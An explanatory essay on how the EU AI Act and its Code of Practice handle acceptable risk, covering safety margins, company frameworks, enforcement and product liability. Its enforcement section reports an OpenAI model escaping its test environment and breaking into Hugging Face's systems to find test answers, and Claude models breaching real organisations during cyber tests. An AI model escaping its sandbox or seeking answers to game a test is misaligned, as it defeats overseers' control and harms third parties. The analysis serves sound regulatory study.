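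Suppose the company's testers give the model too little time and too few tools, which may lower its score by 10 percentage points. Better tools may add another 5 points after release. If the tier's threshold is 50 per cent, the company should then act when the measured score reaches 35 per cent (50 − 10 − 5). A model that scores 38 per cent counts as having reached the tier, although its measured score is 12 points below the threshold.

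The company can base the 10 points on experience, for example if outside researchers got that much more out of its previous model than its own testers did. Assuming that both effects occur in full is cautious, and a company that wants a smaller margin would need evidence that this is unlikely.

Test scores also vary by chance. On a 100-task test, a model whose true score is 35 per cent will sometimes score lower, so the company would have to act at a measured score of about 27 per cent to be 95 per cent confident of catching such a model. With 1,000 tasks, it could wait until about 32.5 per cent and avoid some unnecessary restrictions.

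The margin for safeguards works in a similar way. The detector stops 99 per cent of the 2,000 disguised requests a year, which leaves 20. If determined attackers could cut its success rate to 97 per cent, 60 would get through, so a company with a limit of 50 cannot rely on the detector alone, even though it passed the test easily.

### Deciding whether to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. The same applies if the company can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, so it must consider an upgrade it plans to release next month.

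Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, in a Model Report it writes for the AI Office. The report must also describe how the company made its decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

The company must also specify the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, it might write that the risk is acceptable as long as no public method can bypass the detector. If someone publishes such a method, the company has to update the report.

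The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still provide an interim version with the reasons for proceeding.

### Models that resemble an accepted one

The Code has a lighter procedure for "similarly safe or safer" models, because repeating the whole procedure for a smaller or slightly changed model could waste time. The company compares the new model with a reference model, separately for each risk. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on relevant short tests apart from negligible or harmless increases, and has no other known difference that would materially raise the risk.

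If a model qualifies for a given risk, the company doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the company also doesn't have to update the report every six months, as it must for its most capable models. The company must still decide whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The reference model must have gone through the full assessment and the company must know it well, so in practice it is usually one of the company's own models. However, a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without that assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception spares companies from reassessing old models, but it also means that some reference models have never passed the test in Measure 4.1.

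Small increases can add up. If each new version of the model scores one point more than the last and serves as the reference for the next, the tenth version is ten points above the model the company originally assessed. The Code does not make clear whether a model that skipped parts of the assessment may itself become a reference. The company can avoid the problem by comparing each new version with the last model it assessed in full.

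If a reference model loses its status, for instance because of a serious incident, the company has six months to find another one or complete the missing parts of the assessment.

### What the companies have published

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The AI Office receives their full frameworks, while the public mostly sees summaries and the companies' voluntary safety policies, some of which are older than the Code. These companies were already familiar with tiers, since nine of the twelve policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had capability thresholds.

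OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the framework that OpenAI wrote under the Code. OpenAI decides whether to accept the remaining risk by reviewing the tiers for each kind of risk and incorporating "appropriate safety margins". There are three tiers each for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control. For example, a model in the second cyber tier can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

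The summary describes systemic harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but OpenAI does not state how probable such an incident would have to be before it considered the risk unacceptable. For its safety margin, OpenAI reports treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is cautious, but outsiders cannot tell how much evidence OpenAI needs to rule out a crossing.

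OpenAI defines no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model. But the Code requires tiers for manipulation, so OpenAI needs them in its full framework even if it also has good reasons to rely on monitoring.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June, follows the Code's wording closely. xAI promises to apply its criteria to each risk with a "margin of security" and to proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It refers to risk tiers without describing them and gives no numerical limit. Its two sentences on how it weighs residual risk and reviews the tiers also appear word for word in OpenAI's summary. Shared wording is not a fault in itself, but a sentence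 that fits two companies with different models reveals little about either company's limit.

| Document | Basis for accepting a risk | Numerical limit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary | Tiers for three of the four compulsory risks, safeguards and margins | None for acceptable risk | No separate test in the section on acceptance |
| xAI, June 2026 | Tiers that it does not describe, safeguards and margins | None | Judged, but without a stated method |
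| METR's template, August 2025 | Sample tiers, safeguards and margins | Sample thresholds, such as 50 per cent on eight-hour hacking tasks | Judged, with several possible methods |

Criteria for overall risk are the least developed. One method METR lists is to limit the chance of a particular disaster, such as at most a 10 per cent chance a year that a language model helps somebody damage critical infrastructure. A company could set a similar limit for all disasters together. Like the many small hazards of the emergency-call software, individually acceptable risks might together exceed that limit. For example, four independent risks of 3 per cent a year combine to about 11 per cent.

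Google DeepMind's voluntary framework is vaguer about acceptance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, found that the company linked its capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term. For models that might act against their developers' intentions, Google DeepMind described its levels as illustrative and attached no acceptance criteria to them. Google must include criteria for loss of control in the framework it gives the AI Office, so its public position in 2025 fell short of what the Code requires.

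At the time of that study, Mistral had not published a framework, although it had promised one at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

In its voluntary policy of May 2025, Anthropic committed to pause training more capable models if it could not provide the necessary safeguards. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in the third version, released in February 2026.

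The change does not release Anthropic from Measure 4.2. A signatory that finds a model's systemic risks unacceptable must not proceed, even if its own policy allows it to, and the measure contains no exception for companies whose competitors proceed. Anthropic could leave the Code, but it would then have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

The criteria themselves could still create a conflict. According to Stelling and colleagues, the 2025 versions of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies already allowed the companies to consider competitors' conduct. Under Anthropic's version, if a rival released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards because its model would add only a little risk.

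The argument has some force, because withholding one more model protects hospitals very little if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Companies may also consider rival models when they gather evidence under the Code. But if ten companies each add five successful attacks a year and each calls its share small, hospitals suffer 50 more attacks a year.

The Code's wording also counts against this use of the argument. Signatories must judge the risks "stemming from the model", and they can use a rival's model as a safe reference only if they know it about as well as their own. The Code makes one exception based on other companies' models, which exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is freely available for download. Measure 4.2 contains no similar exception. A signatory may therefore use rivals' models as evidence of how much harm its own would do, but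 it would struggle to justify a risk merely by pointing out that others take it.

### Studies of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve considerably by adopting one another's best provisions.

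Companies scored poorly on the matters covered by Measure 4.1. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none gave reasons in advance why its thresholds and safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that tolerance. No framework contained a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model.

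These scores do not establish that any company has breached the Code. The study used its own criteria, although some resemble the Code's, and it examined only public frameworks, so it could not credit what a company discloses only to the AI Office. It measured whether a commitment exists, not its quality. Scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework.

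The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* collected passages from company documents that correspond to the Code's third draft, but it did not assess legal compliance. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's final safety chapter went far beyond industry practice. That fits the low scores that Stelling and colleagues found a few months later.

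The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral in last place. Two of the three have signed the safety chapter. The index grades companies' safety work in general, not their compliance with the Code, but its results are a reason not to treat a signature as proof of good practice.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades the models themselves in the Code's four risk categories. It uses existing safety tests, reworded versions with the same intent, and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Users can choose between average and worst-case results, since a good average can hide a very poor result in one category, such as biological weapons.

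### Who should set the limit

Each company writes its own criteria for accepting a model's risks, although a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong interest in finding those risks acceptable. According to Stelling and colleagues, almost no company described seeking outside advice or public input on how much risk to tolerate. The Code requires a company to state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, but the company may answer that they do not.

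Defenders of this arrangement can reply that nobody else was ready to set the limits. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and for linking capabilities to those levels. A wrong limit imposed on every company could also do more damage than different limits that each company sets and can correct. And written criteria restrict the company that wrote them. If its framework requires action at 35 per cent and its model scores 40, it has to act or explain itself to the AI Office.

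This explains why companies wrote the first criteria, but it does not show that they should write them alone. The company in the example could publish its proposed limit and ask hospitals to comment before adopting it. Hospitals may know little about language models, but they know how long they can treat patients without access to records, and the company needs that information to judge severity.

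### Whether capability tiers measure risk

Capability is only part of the risk, as in the earlier example of the two persuasive models. Harm also depends on the number of users, how well a model's safeguards work, and how well potential victims protect themselves. METR's template notes that test scores have no clear relationship to the capacity for real harm. If hospitals fix weaknesses the model can exploit, the risk falls although the score stays the same. The risk rises again if criminals find a cheaper way to use the model. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies gave little or no attention to such outside changes.

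The Code partly answers this criticism. Companies have to estimate probability and severity separately under Measure 3.4, monitor the model after release and consider all this evidence when they decide. They may also build risk estimates into the tiers. The tiers therefore work best as a signal to look harder and add safeguards, rather than as a substitute for the risk estimate. But the Code does not specify how much weight the estimate must have in the decision, so a company could still rely on the tiers instead.

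### Moving the limit

A company can also revise its criteria when a model gets close to them. Such changes are hard for outsiders to judge, as xAI's frameworks show. According to Stelling and colleagues, an early draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version of August 2025. By then, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds.

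xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version, did contain a numerical criterion for loss of control. The company would release a system if it was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objected that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control. The limit was also lax, since a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would have passed.

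The December version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still promised "quantitative thresholds", but the June 2026 version has none. The newer version adds coverage of harmful manipulation and a judgement of overall risk, so it is not weaker in every respect. Dropping a bad threshold is no great loss, but xAI did not replace it with a better one that outsiders could check.

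The Code requires companies to keep their criteria up to date, so some revision is unavoidable. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) states that the company expects to change the framework significantly as the science develops. The Code also requires companies to explain in a changelog how and why they changed their framework, and to give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. If our example company raised its tier from 50 to 60 per cent just after a model scored 45, the AI Office would see both the change and its timing.

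### What outsiders can read

The public may see much less. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report needs only a high-level description of the results and the safeguards. It does not have to include the company's detailed reasons for accepting a risk or the size of its safety margin.

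Companies have a good reason for some of this secrecy. A full account of how a filter recognises requests about hospital networks would help attackers avoid it, and a list of the biological questions that a model answers too well would be dangerous. A company may also write more frankly for a supervisor than for journalists and competitors.

These reasons apply more to test questions and technical details than to the limit itself. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a company acts at 35 per cent on a hacking test, allows 15 points for error and tolerates no more than 50 successful requests a year. Hospitals could use these figures to compare companies and prepare for the attacks that may still happen.

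## Who can overrule the provider: the two regimes compared

Hospitals that read a provider's risk limit can object to it, but only public authorities and courts can overrule it. Providers make the first judgement under both regimes, but the regimes differ in what providers judge, who learns of the result and how an authority can reverse it.

| Question | High-risk system (Article 9) | Model with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) |
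|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | The provider | The provider, in a written framework |
| What is judged? | One system, for its intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | One model, for any use |
| Which harms count? | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, even of one person | Large-scale harm in the EU from the most capable models |
| What evidence is needed? | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Model evaluations, risk scenarios and estimates of probability and severity |
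| Who sees it before release? | Usually nobody for Annex III systems, a notified body for some products and biometrics | The AI Office normally receives a report but does not approve the model |
| What if the risk is not acceptable? | Further measures, or no sale | More safeguards, or a restricted or withheld model |
| What is the maximum fine? | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | The same |

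The two regimes cover harms that barely overlap. Article 9 covers the risk that software misses one patient's heart attack, while the Code covers it only if the model could cause such harm on a large scale.

Article 9(5) binds every provider of a high-risk system, while the Code's acceptability test binds only companies that have signed the Code. The European Commission lets signatories withdraw their signature at any time.

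The AI Office has each signatory's criteria in writing and can notice when a company departs from them, whereas a national authority may not look at a hiring tool's documentation until years after the tool's launch.

A provider that follows a cited harmonised standard also has better legal protection than a signatory to the Code, because it gets the presumption of conformity. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, expressly rules out this presumption for codes of practice, although CSET (2025) described the Code as offering it.

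The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, except for small firms fined over a high-risk system, for whom it is the lower. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined up to €300,000 over a high-risk system, and a model provider with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

### Overruling the provider of a system

The hiring tool in the earlier example ranked applicants by postcode and shortlisted 100 too few members of a minority. Once the high-risk rules apply, a rejected applicant could complain to the national market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. According to the European Commission, these authorities can examine a provider's documentation, data sets and source code.

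Article 79, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*, requires the authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. "Risk" here means harm beyond a reasonable and acceptable degree, as in the rule on deployers, so the authority applies its own view of acceptable risk from the start.

Suppose the authority concludes that the provider broke Article 9(5) because the provider could easily have removed the postcode. The authority must then order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. If the provider refuses, the authority can ban the tool in its own country and must notify the other member states. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other member states must act as well.

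Article 80 covers providers that avoid the whole procedure by declaring their system not high-risk. The authority can check that claim, reclassify the system and demand full compliance. It can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules. A tool that ranks applicants would be easy to reclassify because it profiles them.

Article 82 goes furthest because it covers even high-risk systems that comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, an authority that finds that such a system still presents a risk must require measures to remove that risk. It first consults the national body that protects fundamental rights. The provider must correct every copy it has sold in the EU, and the Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified. Since the provider broke no rule by selling the system, it can be fined only if it ignores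 the order.

A system can comply with a law requiring acceptable risk and still present an unacceptable one. One explanation is that Article 9(3) leaves out risks the provider cannot reasonably reduce. Another is that a careful and well-reasoned judgement satisfies Article 9(5) even if the authority would have judged differently. On that reading, Article 82 allows the authority to replace the provider's honest judgement with its own. Providers can object that they cannot know the authority's standard in advance. The Commission's review limits this uncertainty, but only after the authority has acted.

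### Overruling the provider of a model

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing force. Suppose the language model's provider accepts 200 dangerous answers a year about attacks on hospitals. The Office can first demand the provider's documents under Article 91, including the reasons for that limit. If the documents are insufficient, it can use the second power and evaluate the model under Article 92, with independent experts and access to the source code if necessary. Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July 2026.

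Under Article 93, the Commission can then order safeguards if the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, such as the newer detector that leaves only 20 dangerous answers. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

The Commission can use these powers even against a company that follows the Code. If a company breaks its own criteria, the Commission would still have to show a breach of Article 55, but breaking them would be strong evidence of one.

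Staffing limits how often the Commission can do this. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. In November, several civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' declarations, including their test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

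### Enforcement up to December 2026

The power to fine model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, days after two serious incidents became public. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for test answers. Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet. Both companies had informed the Commission before going public, according to Foo (2026).

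The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

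In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and later sent further questions. Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment in response. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the information requests. No fine, recall or formal model evaluation appears to have become public by early December.

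Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release. Signatories of the Code promise to judge systemic risks before they continue development, but a voluntary promise cannot give the Commission powers that the Act does not. The Commission could answer that a company that already sells such models must assess the risks of its whole operation. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar argument, that the incidents may show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would not apply to any model already on the market.

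### Signatories and non-signatories

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories of the whole Code. They include large developers and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Kroet (2025) reports Meta's complaint that the Code restricts innovation.

For signatories, the Commission focuses on adherence to the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Providers that have not signed can expect more information requests and evaluations, and the Commission suggests they supply a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's.

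In a gap analysis, a company such as Meta would have to explain how it decides that a systemic risk is low enough, even though it never promised to write acceptance criteria. The Code thus influences companies that rejected it. This is reasonable as long as the Commission accepts good alternatives, but if it treated every difference from the Code as a defect, the Code would not be voluntary in practice.

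### A triage system on an accepted model

In a hypothetical case, a firm sells software that reads a nurse's notes in the emergency department and rates how urgently each patient needs a doctor. Annex III lists emergency triage systems, so the software is high-risk. It runs on another company's general-purpose model, whose provider has signed the Code and accepted the model's systemic risks.

The triage firm cannot treat the model provider's acceptance of risk as evidence about its own product. The provider assessed whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, not whether the triage software recognises sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The firm also has no right to see the report in which the provider justified its decision.

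The firm can rely on the documentation that the model's provider owes it. Signatories have to supply this within 14 days of a request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the two companies, and Legal 500 notes that breaching these duties can now cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. The firm still has to test the complete software itself.

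Suppose the firm's limit is 30 wrongly rated patients per 1,000 with sepsis, and its test finds 20. The provider then releases a new version of the model that is no better at hacking or biology. Under the Code, this version can count as "similarly safe or safer", so the provider needs no outside evaluators. But it drops details when it shortens the nurses' notes, and the software now misrates 50 patients per 1,000. The risk to patients exceeds the firm's limit, although the systemic risk is unchanged. The agreement should require notice of new versions and let the firm keep the old one while it tests the new one.

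| Risk | Who has to judge it |
|---|---|
| Criminals use the model to attack hospitals | The model's provider |
| The software rates a patient with sepsis as non-urgent | The triage firm |
| A new model version makes the ratings worse | The triage firm |
| A model outage stops triage software in 200 hospitals at once | Each firm for its own customers, probably nobody for the total |

Neither regime clearly covers the outage. Each firm might assume that ambulances can go to a neighbouring hospital, but they may not be able to if that hospital's software depends on the same model. The model's provider can argue that the outage is not a systemic risk, because the danger comes from many hospitals depending on one supplier and systemic risks must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The definition also mentions a model's reach and effects on public health, so the opposite view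 is arguable, but the Code would require criteria for the risk only after the provider had identified it.

Supervision is split in the same way, with a national authority supervising the triage software and the AI Office supervising the model. If one company made both, the Office would normally supervise both, but CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The national authority can order the triage firm to correct the software or change models, but it cannot order the model's provider to improve the model.

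The triage firm can complain to the Commission about the model's provider under Article 89(2). Patients cannot use the AI Office's complaint tool for this because, according to Help Net Security, it does not cover the duties of model providers. The firm's complaint would probably fail if the documentation was accurate, because Article 55 does not require a model to read nurses' notes well.

### The Digital Services Act

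The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, also deals with systemic risk but has no acceptability test. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks such as illegal content and harm to minors. They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to mitigate those risks, and independent auditors check their compliance every year.

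Suppose a video platform recommends self-harm content to 100,000 minors a year, and taking every reasonable measure would cut this to 20,000. Under the DSA, the platform meets its duty by taking those measures. Under an acceptability test, it might also have to stop recommending videos to minors altogether if the remaining 20,000 were judged too many.

Under the DSA approach, regulators do not have to argue over how much harm is tolerable and can concentrate on missing measures. On 2 December 2026, for example, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what "effective mitigating measures" they had taken against apps that create fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The weakness of this approach is that a grave risk may remain after a provider has done everything reasonable.

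The duty to "assess and mitigate" in Article 55 of the AI Act is closer to the DSA than to Article 9. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it owes only reasonable mitigation, though the Commission's power to withdraw a model counts against this argument.

### The case for each way of setting the bar

Article 9 requires residual risk to be acceptable but lets the provider, which knows the product and its use, decide what level is acceptable. With thousands of systems on sale, no authority could set a suitable limit for each or approve them all in advance. Harm from one system tends to appear case by case, so an authority can often stop it before it spreads. The drawback is that authorities learn of the risk when the first people are harmed, and authorities in different countries may disagree about the same product until the Commission decides.

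The Code suits a small number of companies whose models change quickly. A single office can read all their frameworks, compare them and question a lax limit, and the companies can revise their tiers without waiting for a new law. But the companies set their own limits and benefit from generous ones. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading developers also want industry-led safety standards, which would give them more influence.

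Recall works better for triage software than for a model that criminals have already copied. This is a good reason for the Code to require providers to submit their reasoning to the AI Office by the time of release. It is also a reason to go further, because a company that tells the AI Office it accepts 200 dangerous answers a year can still release the model without the Office's permission.

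## Acceptable risk and product liability

An authority can recall a dangerous product and fine its provider, but neither measure compensates a patient who has already been harmed. The patient has to sue for compensation, and the court decides whether the product was safe enough. The provider's judgement that the risk was acceptable does not bind the court.

Since the 1980s, people in the EU have been able to claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched that day under neither set of rules, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

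Software now counts as a product, even if customers only use it online. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product may still be liable.

### Where the new rules are ready

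Unlike the AI Act, the Product Liability Directive works through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had passed theirs by August. Germany published its act on 27 October, and Latvia's parliament adopted a law on 29 October. A few days before the deadline, at least five of the 27 member states had therefore passed their laws.

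Other member states will transpose the directive late. The Swedish parliament planned to vote on 25 November on a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft law. In August, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Where a member state transposes the directive late, a claimant generally cannot rely on it against a private company. Courts must interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. This may not be enough for a patient harmed by stand-alone software, because it was never clear that the old rules covered software.

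### When a product is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale, the needs of its intended users, and any recall. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court also considers any failure to do so. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the EU's Court of Justice held that patients who depend on such devices are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety.

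Under Article 9(5) of the AI Act, the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, whereas under this test a judge decides what safety the public may expect. Of the five readings of "acceptable", the one based on the values of society is closest to the liability test. A provider that stops reducing a risk because the next safeguard would cost more than the harm it prevents may satisfy another reading of Article 9 and still lose in court.

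### How the AI Act enters a liability case

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. However, the court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaches mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the risk of the damage in question. Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act probably count as such requirements.

A claimant would struggle to prove a breach by arguing that the remaining risk was too high, because Article 9 sets no acceptable level. They would do better to show that the provider overlooked a foreseeable misuse, skipped a feasible design improvement or did not set a threshold before testing. A formal error, such as registering the system late, would probably not be enough, since registration does not protect anyone from a missed diagnosis.

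Claimants cannot rely on a breach of the high-risk rules before those rules apply, or while a system is exempt because it was already on the market. The maker of such a system is still liable if it is defective.

A product can comply with the AI Act and still be defective. Safety requirements are only one of the circumstances a court considers, so a provider that has followed a harmonised standard can still be liable. The directive exempts a manufacturer if compliance with legal requirements caused the defect, but only if the law required it to build the product that way. A provider can hardly argue that Article 9 compelled it to accept a 7 per cent miss rate. If an authority orders measures against a compliant but dangerous system, the court can also consider that order.

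### The acceptance file in court

Unlike the AI Act, the new directive gives injured people a way to find out why a provider accepted a risk. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product is defective, although the defendant may rebut this presumption.

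A claimant would naturally ask for the provider's acceptance criteria, test reports and records of its trade-offs. The German act goes further than the directive. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), courts can also order suppliers and market surveillance authorities to disclose evidence in cases to which they are not parties. A patient who sues the maker of a triage system could therefore ask the court for documents from the company that supplied its language model. That company may refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption against the defendant.

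Countries also differ on whether courts can order a defendant to create new documents. The survey *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile existing information into a new document, while Finland's draft limits such orders to how existing evidence is presented.

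### The development risk defence

Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered when the product went on the market or while it was within the manufacturer's control. The defence spares companies a liability that might discourage them from developing new products, but it leaves the injured person without compensation for harm caused by a defective product.

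The leading judgment on the almost identical defence in the old directive is *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997). Under British law, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission sued because it thought this test let producers escape liability merely by being as careful as their competitors.

The Court of Justice held that what a producer actually knew is irrelevant. The test, as Hogan Lovells quotes the judgment, is the objective state of knowledge "of which the producer is presumed to have been informed". That includes the most advanced research, whatever the practice in the producer's industry, but only if the knowledge was accessible at the time. The Court's Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, had contrasted a study in an international English-language journal with one by an academic in Manchuria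 published only in a local Chinese-language journal.

The Commission still lost, because British law required judges to interpret the provision in line with the directive and the Commission could not point to a judgment in which they had failed to do so.

Tesauro's example is dated. AI researchers usually post their work online, and anyone can translate it in seconds, so an AI provider will rarely be able to claim that a published finding was inaccessible. Unpublished results in a competitor's files are a better example today.

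### Software that the maker can still update

A manufacturer controls a product for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. Manufacturers of most AI software therefore keep control for years after the sale, which affects two defences.

Article 11(1)(c) exempts a manufacturer if the defect probably arose only after the sale. Under Article 11(2), this exemption does not cover defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. That limit does not apply to the development risk defence, which refers separately to the period of control.

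Suppose a company launches software for reading chest scans in 2029. In 2031 a paper shows that networks of this type overlook tumours near metal implants, and in 2032 the software misses such a tumour. Nobody could have discovered the weakness at launch, but by 2032 the company could have read the paper and issued an update or a warning. The company might argue that the words "or during the period" of control in the article let it choose the launch date. That reading would make the mention of control pointless, and a court is more likely to hold that the defence ended when the weakness became discoverable.

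### National exceptions

Under Article 18, member states may keep existing rules that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new rules of this kind, but only for specific categories of products and only if the rules are proportionate and justified by the public interest. The Commission has up to six months to give an opinion on proposed new rules.

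Freeman and colleagues list nine states that keep the defence, sometimes with exceptions: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Finland still excludes it entirely. Reed Smith adds that Hungary limits the defence for medicines taken as instructed, and Germany limits it for genetically engineered products. In the metal implants example, a Finnish patient harmed in 2030 could therefore receive compensation for a defect for which a Danish patient would receive none.

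### Discoverable knowledge and accepted practice

The AI Act measures providers against the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft risk management standard equates with accepted good practice. The development risk defence is stricter in two ways. It is judged against the most advanced accessible knowledge, which puts it on the top step of the Kalkar ladder, and it depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, not on whether a remedy existed.

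If only one research group has described the problem with implants and no competitor tests for it, the company may well meet Article 8(1) of the AI Act without testing for it either. But it could not use the defence, because the finding was accessible. It would also lose the defence if everyone knew about the problem but nobody could fix it.

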